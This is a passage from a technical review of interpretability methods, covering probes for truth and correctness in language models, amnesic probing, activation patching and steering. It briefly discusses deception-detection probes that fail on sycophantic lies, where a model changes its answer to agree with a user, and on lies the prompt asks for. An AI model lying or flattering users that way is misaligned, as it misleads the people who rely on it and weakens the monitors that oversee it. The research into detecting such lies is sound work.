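The word "orthogonal" overstates these results. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a cosine of 0.3 is evidence of some shared structure. Noise in training also lowers the cosine. If random noise contributes half of the squared length of each weight vector, two probes for the same signal will have a cosine of about 0.5. A fair comparison requires the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

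A low cosine between two directions can be misleading. In the original version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues found no cosine above 0.31 between directions for different kinds of question, and took this as evidence that models store different kinds of correctness separately. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the cosine between the directions for science questions and for biology exam questions was between −0.15 and 0.15. Yet the science direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points over cloze scoring, while the biology direction did not raise it at all. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 examples and may have been mostly noise.

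A further problem is that the ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, even those in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The corrected cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the data have a variance of 1 along the first axis but only 0.001 along the second. The probes then give almost the same scores, so the corrected cosine is 0.95. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which wrongly suggests that they give opposite scores.

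In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because one of the two probes was trained on the test domain and was nearly always right there. Any probe whose scores correlate highly with that probe's scores must do well too. Computing the corrected cosine also requires labelled data from the test domain, and anyone with such data can measure transfer directly.

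### One truth signal or many

Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". Their main evidence is that probes still transferred poorly when trained on more varied data. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. So did the best weighted combination of six single-task probes, even with weights fitted to the seventh task. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

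Poulis and colleagues found that the probe direction depends on the prompt. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes trained on these prompts had directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without the question. At some layers, the probes trained without the question did much worse on statements that followed it.

Ying and colleagues reply that failed transfer between two tasks doesn't prove that no general direction exists, because a probe trained on one task may not find it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds, including logical, ethical and fictional ones. Probes transferred well between these, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks for dishonesty, so a true statement counts as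 the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best probe for that domain.

They also extracted five mutually perpendicular directions, each trained on all domains together, and all five separated true from false well in every domain. Perpendicular directions can therefore carry much the same information, so a low cosine between two directions is, on its own, weaker evidence that they carry different information.

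But the mixed probe could have succeeded even if the domains share no signal, because its training data included every domain in the test. In the two-dimensional sketch, trivia and word problems share no signal, yet a probe that points up and to the right separates correct from incorrect answers in both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.

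Azizian and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and about as well as a probe made by summing their weight vectors. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other in the sum. However, seven orthogonal directions should also have reduced accuracy more. Each would have a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with their sum, so an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.73 if the noise were equal in all directions. The small loss suggests that the directions share a component or that the noise is uneven.

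Testing a probe on a task left out of training is more informative, but the evidence from such tests is mixed. Training on six tasks was not enough for Azizian and colleagues' probes to transfer to a new one. In a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. The number and variety of tasks may explain the difference. The studies also used different labels, since Azizian and colleagues' probes judged the model's own answers and most of Ying and colleagues' probes judged statements written by others.

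Both sides support training a detector on every task it is likely to be used on. Leaving one whole task out of training at a time then gives an estimate of how well the detector will do on an unforeseen task. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

### More plausible false statements

A probe can also fail on a familiar subject if the false statements become more plausible. Azaria and Mitchell made many of their false statements by inserting random wrong values into templates, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* reproduced their results, then built a harder test.

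The study measured plausibility by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. It kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% of possible versions with the lowest perplexity. It then chose a false version with a perplexity at most 10% above that of the true one. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the results for probes trained on other topics were:

| Topic | Original statements | Plausible statements | Plausible statements, probe retrained on such statements |
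|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Average of five topics | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Retraining recovered only about two points of the nine-point drop in the average, so most of the drop comes from harder statements and only a little from a failure to transfer. The figures for animals are based on 116 sentences and have a margin of error of about nine points, but the drop there is too large to be due to chance.

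The study also tested probes on answers the models had generated themselves. It sampled ten answers to each trivia question, used GPT-4o mini to label them right or wrong, and kept the questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. For Llama, even probes trained on such answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the layer, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this result. Recognising hard questions doesn't help a probe when half of the answers to every question are right. The low scores therefore suggest that these probes had little information about the particular answer, at least on questions where the model is most inconsistent. They don't show how the probes would do on ordinary trivia, where difficulty helps predict errors.

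### Errors that resemble correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* explains that detectors miss some factual errors because of how the model arrives at them. A model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago, and it can use this association to state correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. It has no such association for an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, so it produces a plausible city.

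The study separated these errors with an experiment on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It gave each model 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as "associated", meaning it depended strongly on the name. All other errors counted as "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

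In a later layer, the hidden states of unassociated errors formed a distinct cluster, while those of associated errors overlapped with correct answers. The study trained a separate detector for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
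| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Each detector was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on, so poor transfer doesn't explain the low scores for associated errors. These errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers even with suitable training data. The study may exaggerate the contrast with other errors, because it selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the name, which is also typical of correct recall. Still, the probe beat guessing on associated errors, so hidden states may contain a little information about truth as well as about recall.

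The study's evidence on transfer between the two kinds of error comes from fine-tuning Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new prompts that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors worked poorly for both kinds, with refusal rates of 33% for associated errors and 23.5% for unassociated ones.

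A single overall score can hide this weakness. A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. With Llama's mixture, a detector with the same AUROC as the probe on each kind would have an overall AUROC of 0.89, because 84% of the errors are unassociated. The share of associated errors rises from 16% to about 29% among the most popular people in the dataset, who are probably closer to the people users ask about.

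## How to test whether the model uses what a probe decodes

Even if a probe transfers to new tasks and beats every predictor based on the text, changing the information it decodes might not change the model's answer accordingly. A toy model shows how a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use.

### A perfect probe for an unused digit

Suppose the final hidden state for a sum has only two coordinates. One is the correct hundreds digit *t*. The other is a digit *m* that the model computes less reliably, and the model prints *m*:

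$$h = (t,\ m), \qquad \text{output} = m$$

When a false carry leads the model to answer 327 + 471 with 898, the hidden state is (7, 8). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 7. The probe is right on every sum, including those the model gets wrong, so its error-only accuracy is 100%. But setting *t* to 0 leaves (0, 8), and the model still prints 8, so the correct digit has no effect on the answer.

Training can leave such a coordinate in place, because it doesn't penalise information that later layers never use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode depth, distance and the most recent unclosed bracket from these models. Deleting the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made it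 collapse.

In the toy model, a probe trained only on sums the model gets right can make it look as if the model uses the correct digit when it doesn't. On those sums *t* and *m* are always equal, so weights of (½, ½) fit as well as (1, 0). Deleting the (½, ½) direction from (7, 8) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so the output coordinate falls from 8 to 0.5, but only because the direction overlaps with *m*. This is another reason to train ground-truth probes on many sums the model gets wrong.

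### A weak signal that drives the output

A model can also use information that a linear probe fails to decode. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates that are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a later MLP block adds a carry whenever their signs match. Logistic regression trained to predict the carry gives both coordinates a weight of zero and does no better than guessing, because neither coordinate alone predicts the carry. But flipping the sign of either one always changes whether the block adds a carry.

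Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes decode and what the model uses, in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape deleted, then copied the hidden state of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the state had no effect. With three or four shapes, copying one shape's state moved the count only part of the way, which fits the probe results showing that the signal is imprecise.

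A plot of probe accuracy by layer can't show where a model uses the information that the probe decodes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, probe accuracy was saturated at every layer, while edits had their largest effect at layer 5.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much of the hidden state a property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores are not on a common scale. To compare the properties, they reconstruct the hidden states from all of them, then measure how much worse the reconstruction gets when they leave each one out. This still measures only what the hidden states contain, and they note that it can't establish what role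 a property plays in the model's computation.

### Removing the information

Three standard tests edit the hidden state along the probe's direction *w* and then let the model finish its computation. One formula covers them all:

$$h' = h + \frac{q - w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The edit changes *w* · *h* to a new value *q* and leaves the component of *h* orthogonal to *w* unchanged. Removal sets *q* to zero, patching sets it to the value of *w* · *h* from a run on another prompt, and steering sets it to the original value plus or minus a chosen amount.

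Setting *q* to zero projects the direction out of the hidden state. Once is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property in other directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and project its directions out of the hidden states.
2. Train a new probe on the result and project out its directions too. Continue until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common label.
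3. Run the rest of the model on the edited states and measure its performance.
4. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.
5. Give the model the removed label back as an extra input and retrain the last step. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

The experiment tested BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the input word correctly 94% of the time when the word was visible.

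| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Removing the part of speech hurt BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions, which is evidence that BERT uses it. The errors were also the kind to expect from a model that had lost the part of speech. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, the removal changed its prediction from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 after it.

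Phrase starts were easy to decode, but removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt its performance. This result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal hurt performance, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

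The grammatical relations show the method's main weakness. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything, whatever the directions mean. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the one from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. For part of speech, which has 45 classes, accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 94% after removing 45 random directions. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

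Mean projection suits the probes for sums well because it removes few dimensions. It removes one direction for a yes-or-no label, the difference between the two class means, and at most nine of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions for a digit.

If removing a property doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not use that property, or it may still have access to it. Linear removal leaves nonlinear traces, another token may hold a copy, and later layers can rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A researcher should train new probes after the edited layer before concluding anything from unchanged behaviour.

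### Patching from another run

Activation patching inserts a state that the model has computed itself, for a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three forward passes. For a carry, the steps would be:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "327+471=", and a corrupted one, "327+481=". The correct answers are 798 and 808.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states.
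3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the scores for 7 and 8 as the next digit.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved one, and record how far the scores move towards 7.
5. Repeat this for other layers, tokens and pairs of sums.

The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. The answer to "327+571=" also begins with 8, but this prompt changes the hundreds digit of the second number instead of the carry. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

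Patching a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Patching a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. The results can differ when two components contribute to the answer. If the model needs both, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one breaks the answer. If either is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when the usual one fails. In one study, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

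Even when patching clearly changes the output, the result doesn't show which part of the patched state caused the change. In the toy model, patching (7, 7) into a run with (8, 8) changes the output to 7, although the output doesn't depend on the correct digit *t*. A better test uses two runs with the same output but different correct digits, such as (7, 8) and (8, 8), and patches only along the probe's direction. The output then stays at 8 because the model doesn't use *t*.

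Patching along a single direction has a trap of its own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe. Give the toy model a third coordinate *d* that is zero on every ordinary input, and let the output be *m* + 2*d*. Now patch from (7, 8, 0) into (8, 8, 0) along the direction (1, 0, 1):

$$(8,\ 8,\ 0) + \frac{7 - 8}{2}\,(1,\ 0,\ 1) = (7.5,\ 8,\ -0.5), \qquad \text{output} = 8 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 7$$

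The output changes to the correct digit of the other run because the difference in *t* has activated *d*, which never varies in normal operation. This makes it look as if the model uses *t*. Patching along *t* and *d* separately exposes the illusion, because neither patch changes the output.

A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would give no weight to a coordinate that never varies. The risk of choosing a direction that includes such a coordinate is greater when a researcher searches for the direction whose patch changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction this way, inside an MLP layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They argue that this problem is less likely in the residual stream, where most probes get their input.

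Effects measured one component at a time may also fail to carry over when something else changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this with four readings of the output score *y*. They combine the normal and changed outputs of an earlier component (*a* and *a*′) with those of a later one (*b* and *b*′):

$$\big[y(a', b') - y(a', b)\big] - \big[y(a, b') - y(a, b)\big]$$

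If the result is zero, the later component has the same effect whether or not the earlier one has changed. Ordinary patching generally doesn't provide the two readings with *a*′, because the later component recomputes its output when the earlier one changes. For one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, so the usual assumption was safe for that pair.

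### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the hidden state and lets the model continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A single large shift reveals little, so it is better to test several values of α in both directions, starting with shifts no larger than the differences between ordinary inputs. If the model uses the information, its behaviour should change gradually and in the predicted way. For digits on a circle, rotating the state by 36 degrees should raise the printed digit by one, and rotating it by 72 degrees should raise it by two. An edit that only damages the state would be unlikely to produce that sequence.

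If the push doesn't change the behaviour, it may be too small or at the wrong layer or token, or the model may not use the direction. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction can control it, but the model may not normally control the behaviour that way. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested directly whether it does.

One study steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature that earlier work had linked to unfamiliar names. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. On 400 questions about people, films, cities and songs the model didn't know, steering raised abstentions from 132 to 316. A response counted as an abstention if it gave no answer because the model expressed uncertainty, declined, or rejected the name.

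This steering pushed the feature to about 118, while its highest value on 400 similar questions without steering was 31.7. Che and Li then set the feature to fixed values on those questions, at the last token of the name only, and found a clear effect only at values it never reached without steering. The model abstained 148 times without an edit and 154 times with the feature at 15.5, a high but natural value, a difference well within the margin of error. With the feature at 118, it abstained 196 times.

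They also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Installation copies the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name, and removal does the reverse. In a third test, called rescue, they disturb the model at an earlier layer, restore the feature at a later one, and measure how much of the change in behaviour disappears. They express installation and removal as shares of the natural difference in behaviour between the two kinds of question. For installation, that is

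$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{behaviour with installed value} - \text{behaviour without it}}{\text{natural difference}}$$

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Difference of class means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of class means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for singular and plural, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

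A representation can pass all three tests, as the features for singular and plural do when tested on the choice of verb form. The unknown-name feature transfers little of the difference, though the estimate comes from 148 pairs of questions and the true share could be somewhat larger. Che and Li conclude that a feature's tracking a concept and steering a behaviour is not enough to show that the model uses it.

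In Llama, the direction was nearly sufficient for abstention but hardly necessary. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information, so editing one token would remove only one copy. Che and Li saw a similar gap with a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

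### Controls

Any edit can do damage, so each test needs a comparison with random directions. For steering, the random vectors should have the same length as the chosen one. For removal, the random control should match both the number of directions removed and the size of the resulting change. Removing 45 random directions out of 768 takes away about 6% of a state's squared length on average, while removing directions that separate classes may take away much more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues matched only the number of directions, so their random control was easy to beat.

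In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features related to a truth probe from Gemma 2 9B while it labelled statements "True" or "False", and reported the size of each edit. Removing one set of 16 features shortened the hidden state by 13.9%, and removing another shortened it by only 5.7%. The smaller edit changed more answers, so its size can't explain its effect. They chose the features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half.

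The output must also remain coherent, because we learn nothing about the property from an edit that makes the model print nonsense. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, every output was still "True" or "False". That check is weak for a yes-or-no task, because a model that had become biased towards "False" would also pass. Asking the model whether the statement is false, as well as whether it is true, would help to distinguish a changed judgement from a preference for one word.

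The last controls measure the edit itself. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use probes trained on separate data to measure how thoroughly an edit changes the target property (completeness) and how little it changes others (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. For removing a property with *k* possible values, completeness is

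$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

where δ is the total variation distance between the new probe's probabilities and an even split. If the probe still gives 90% to one of two values, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

They tested edits to BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural. The other property, which the edits should have left alone, was the number of a nearby noun, as in "the boy with the keys". In the last layer, the best settings gave:

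| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Switching singular and plural, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Switching singular and plural, nonlinear (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Switching the value was much more complete than removing it. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and the new probes had not been trained on hidden states like that. The nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and the linear one in layers 10 to 12, so a method that works in one layer needs to be checked again in another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer switching method in Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M.

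Switching also allows a more specific prediction. If an edit only damaged the representation, BERT would choose between "lock" and "locks" at random and be right about half the time. With the linear switch, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings, so it was choosing the verb form that matched the inserted value.

### What the information is used for

A model could use a signal about correctness to produce an answer, to judge an answer already in the text, or to abstain. Evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the others. In the toy model, *t* has no effect on the printed digit. But if a user then asks whether 898 is right, an attention head could copy *t* from the earlier token and the model could reply "no". Deleting *t* would then leave the sum unchanged but make the judgement worse.

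A model might use a decoded value to produce an answer, to judge one, or to decide whether to abstain, and each use needs its own measurement. If the model uses the value to produce its answer, inserting a different value should make it print that value. To test judging, a researcher should keep the sum and the answer in the prompt fixed, so that only the verdict can change. To test abstaining, the researcher should count refusals separately from right and wrong answers. Otherwise an edit that makes the model decline more often could seem to reduce errors even if it corrected none.

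In Che and Li's tests, a feature that can change whether Gemma answers a question did not help it recall facts. Earlier researchers had steered Gemma with this feature, which represents known names, and made it answer a question about a non-existent player that it would otherwise have declined. Che and Li used 500 pairs of questions, each asking about the same thing once by its common name and once by a rare alias. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

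## What interventions have shown

### Producing an answer

Carries are a good test of whether a model uses decoded information to produce its answer, because changing a carry by one should change the printed digit by one. Wen and colleagues tried to change the carry in Qwen3-4B by steering, in columns whose raw sum ends in 3. The correct digit in such a column is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of correctly printed 4s and 5s, then pushed individual states along the line between the two averages. They report how large the push had to be to change the digit in four representative cases, with positive pushes leading from 4 towards 5:

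| Correct digit | Printed digit | Carry potential | Push that changes the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | about 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | about 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | about −0.5 |

The wrong digits flipped at smaller pushes than the right ones, as they should if errors lie close to the boundary between two digits.

The experiment is weak evidence that the model uses the carry, because it changes the hidden state at the last layer, where only a normalisation and the unembedding follow. The change is along a direction from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5. A large enough change in that direction would almost certainly turn a 4 into a 5, even if the direction had nothing to do with carries. The size of the change needed mainly reflects how close the scores for 4 and 5 already were.

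A better test would apply the same vector to a column whose raw sum ends in 6, where a higher carry turns a 7 into an 8. The model should print 8 if the vector represents the carry, but not if the vector only favours 5 over 4. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that shifts along a probe's carry direction did not control the answer by themselves, which is a further reason for caution.

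The four cases also allow a rough check of the noise model, assuming that the model's estimate of the potential changes in proportion to the push and that its estimates for the two correct digits are accurate. A push of 0.5 then shifts the estimated carry potential by about 0.37. The estimate would be about 1.78 instead of 2.00 for the wrong 4, and about 2.07 instead of 1.96 for the wrong 5. These deviations are roughly four and two times the fitted noise level of 0.05. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier sign that the formula predicts too few errors.

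Patching can show at which layer a model settles on an answer. Informal experiments from a 2026 forum discussion tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, using products such as 7 × 24 = 168. One participant averaged the hidden states of many problems with the same answer, or with the same digit in a given place, and patched the average into a different problem. When the patch was applied at layer 20, the model hardly ever printed the patched-in answer. The probability that it did rose between layers 22 and 24, then levelled off.

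Another participant's linear probe at layer 20 predicted the printed digit only 50.8% of the time, which fits the patching result. But the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the model has probably not multiplied anything yet. Attention may already have brought in enough information about the two factors to guess the digit well. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. A patch at layer 20 probably fails because later layers can still read the real factors and compute the real answer. Patching therefore finds the point after which the model no longer recomputes the answer, which can be much later than where a probe first beats chance.

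In a small enough task, researchers know exactly what information the model needs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studies models with two layers and one attention head per layer. Probes can decode both the type of the most recent unclosed bracket and the nesting depth (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the sequence "([{}])"), but the models need only the type to close a bracket correctly.

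Deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points for pairs at least ten positions apart, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4 points. Patching traced the crucial step to the second layer's attention block, since a correct hidden state restored none of the lost accuracy when inserted before that block and all of it when inserted after.

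Blocking the link is the more severe intervention, however, because it removes everything the model could learn directly from the matching bracket at that step, while deleting a direction removes only a linear trace of one property. The probes were also applied to the output of the second layer, after the attention step. In a further experiment, editing the vectors that determine where the head attends suggested that depth and distance help the head find the right bracket. The model may therefore use depth earlier and no longer use it by the time the probe decodes it.

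The same architecture gave a similar result when it learned to match a verb to its subject with up to three distracting nouns between them. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Both tasks depend on retrieving a single token, which may make this kind of result more likely. An addition model has to combine several digits, so it may spread its information more widely.

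### Judging an answer

A model can compute the right total and still accept a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution states the sum, 5 + 8 = 13, and then the answer, that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers replaced 13 with another number from 10 to 19 in the sum, in the answer or in both.

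A model scored a point only if it both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version. Guessing at random would score 25%, and calling every solution valid would score 0%.

| Where the solution says 16 instead of 13 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 60.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
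| Both | 12.4% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 41.0% |

All four models always gave the right total when they had to complete the sum themselves. They could also tell that something was wrong when the two numbers in the solution differed, but they mostly accepted a wrong number when it appeared twice. Qwen2.5-Math, which was nearly perfect on single errors, was the worst on repeated ones.

Bertolazzi and colleagues searched the models for the connections that produce the verdict. They used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches instead of running the model once for each. A few hundred connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce almost all of the difference in scores between "valid" and "invalid". Most were in the middle layers, at the token where the solution gives its final answer.

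Several attention heads compare digits. One head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, attends strongly between a digit of the sum and the corresponding digit of the answer if the two match. With 13 in the sum and 16 in the answer, it links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. If the wrong result, 16, appears in both places, it links both pairs, as it does in a correct solution. Such "consistency heads" can detect a contradiction between the sum and the answer, but they do not distinguish a repeated error from a correct result.

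To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen2.5 1.5B on solutions with repeated errors and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions that had an error only in the sum. The model then rejected far more of the wrong solutions, while patching six randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect. But the researchers also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1, and by up to 3.4 in the other models. The experiment therefore shows that the heads can control the verdict when they are much more active than usual, but not how much they affect it at normal strength.

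Linear probes suggest why the models don't compare the solution with their own total. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct total from solutions with repeated errors. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the upper layers, above the consistency heads. The researchers conclude that the model checks the solution before it has finished computing the total.

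To supply the missing information early, they then took the hidden state at layer 22 from the first digit of the sum's result and added it to the state at layer 1 for the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone hardly fell.

The choice of tokens helps explain why this works. Every total in the experiment lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong. At the token "1", the upper layers prepare to predict the next digit, which should be 3. Adding this state at the token "6" combines information about the correct digit and the written digit early enough for the middle layers to use both. The gain was smaller in Llama, possibly because it writes a number such as 16 as a single token, so there is no separate token for the first digit at which it predicts the second.

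This is strong evidence that the correct total, although decodable, plays little part in the model's normal verdict, but weaker evidence that timing is the only reason. The architecture would still allow the model to learn to retrieve the total from the earlier token, using attention heads in the last few layers. The comparison between models is also mixed. Phi-3 caught the most repeated errors and Qwen2.5-Math the fewest, yet probes could already decode the total to some extent from the middle layers of both.

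A further control would be to add the layer-22 state from a different sum, such as 5 + 9. If the model uses the content of the added state, it should reject 5 + 8 = 13 and accept 5 + 8 = 14. Without this control, part of the gain could come from a general change in how the model judges solutions. A simple bias towards "invalid" is an unlikely explanation, though, because each wrong solution is scored together with its correct version.

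The experiments cover only sums of two single-digit numbers in models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, and the models had to give their verdict immediately. A model that first writes out the sum again can compare two numbers in the text, which its consistency heads already do well.

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" or "Actually" and then correct a mistake. In a preliminary weekend experiment, an independent researcher looked for a direction in the hidden states that triggers this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researcher cut off solutions to competition problems about halfway through and changed the last number to create an error. This produced about 49,000 pairs of altered and unaltered solutions, and the researcher kept the roughly 21,000 in which the change made words like "Wait" clearly more likely.

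The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups at layer 20 gave a candidate direction. Patching only the component along this direction transferred most of the effect on these words. Holding that component at a high value made the model correct itself when there was no mistake. When it was held at a low value, the model continued after an obvious error, such as the statement that Tokyo is the capital of France. Most of the effect passed through later layers rather than directly raising the score for "Wait".

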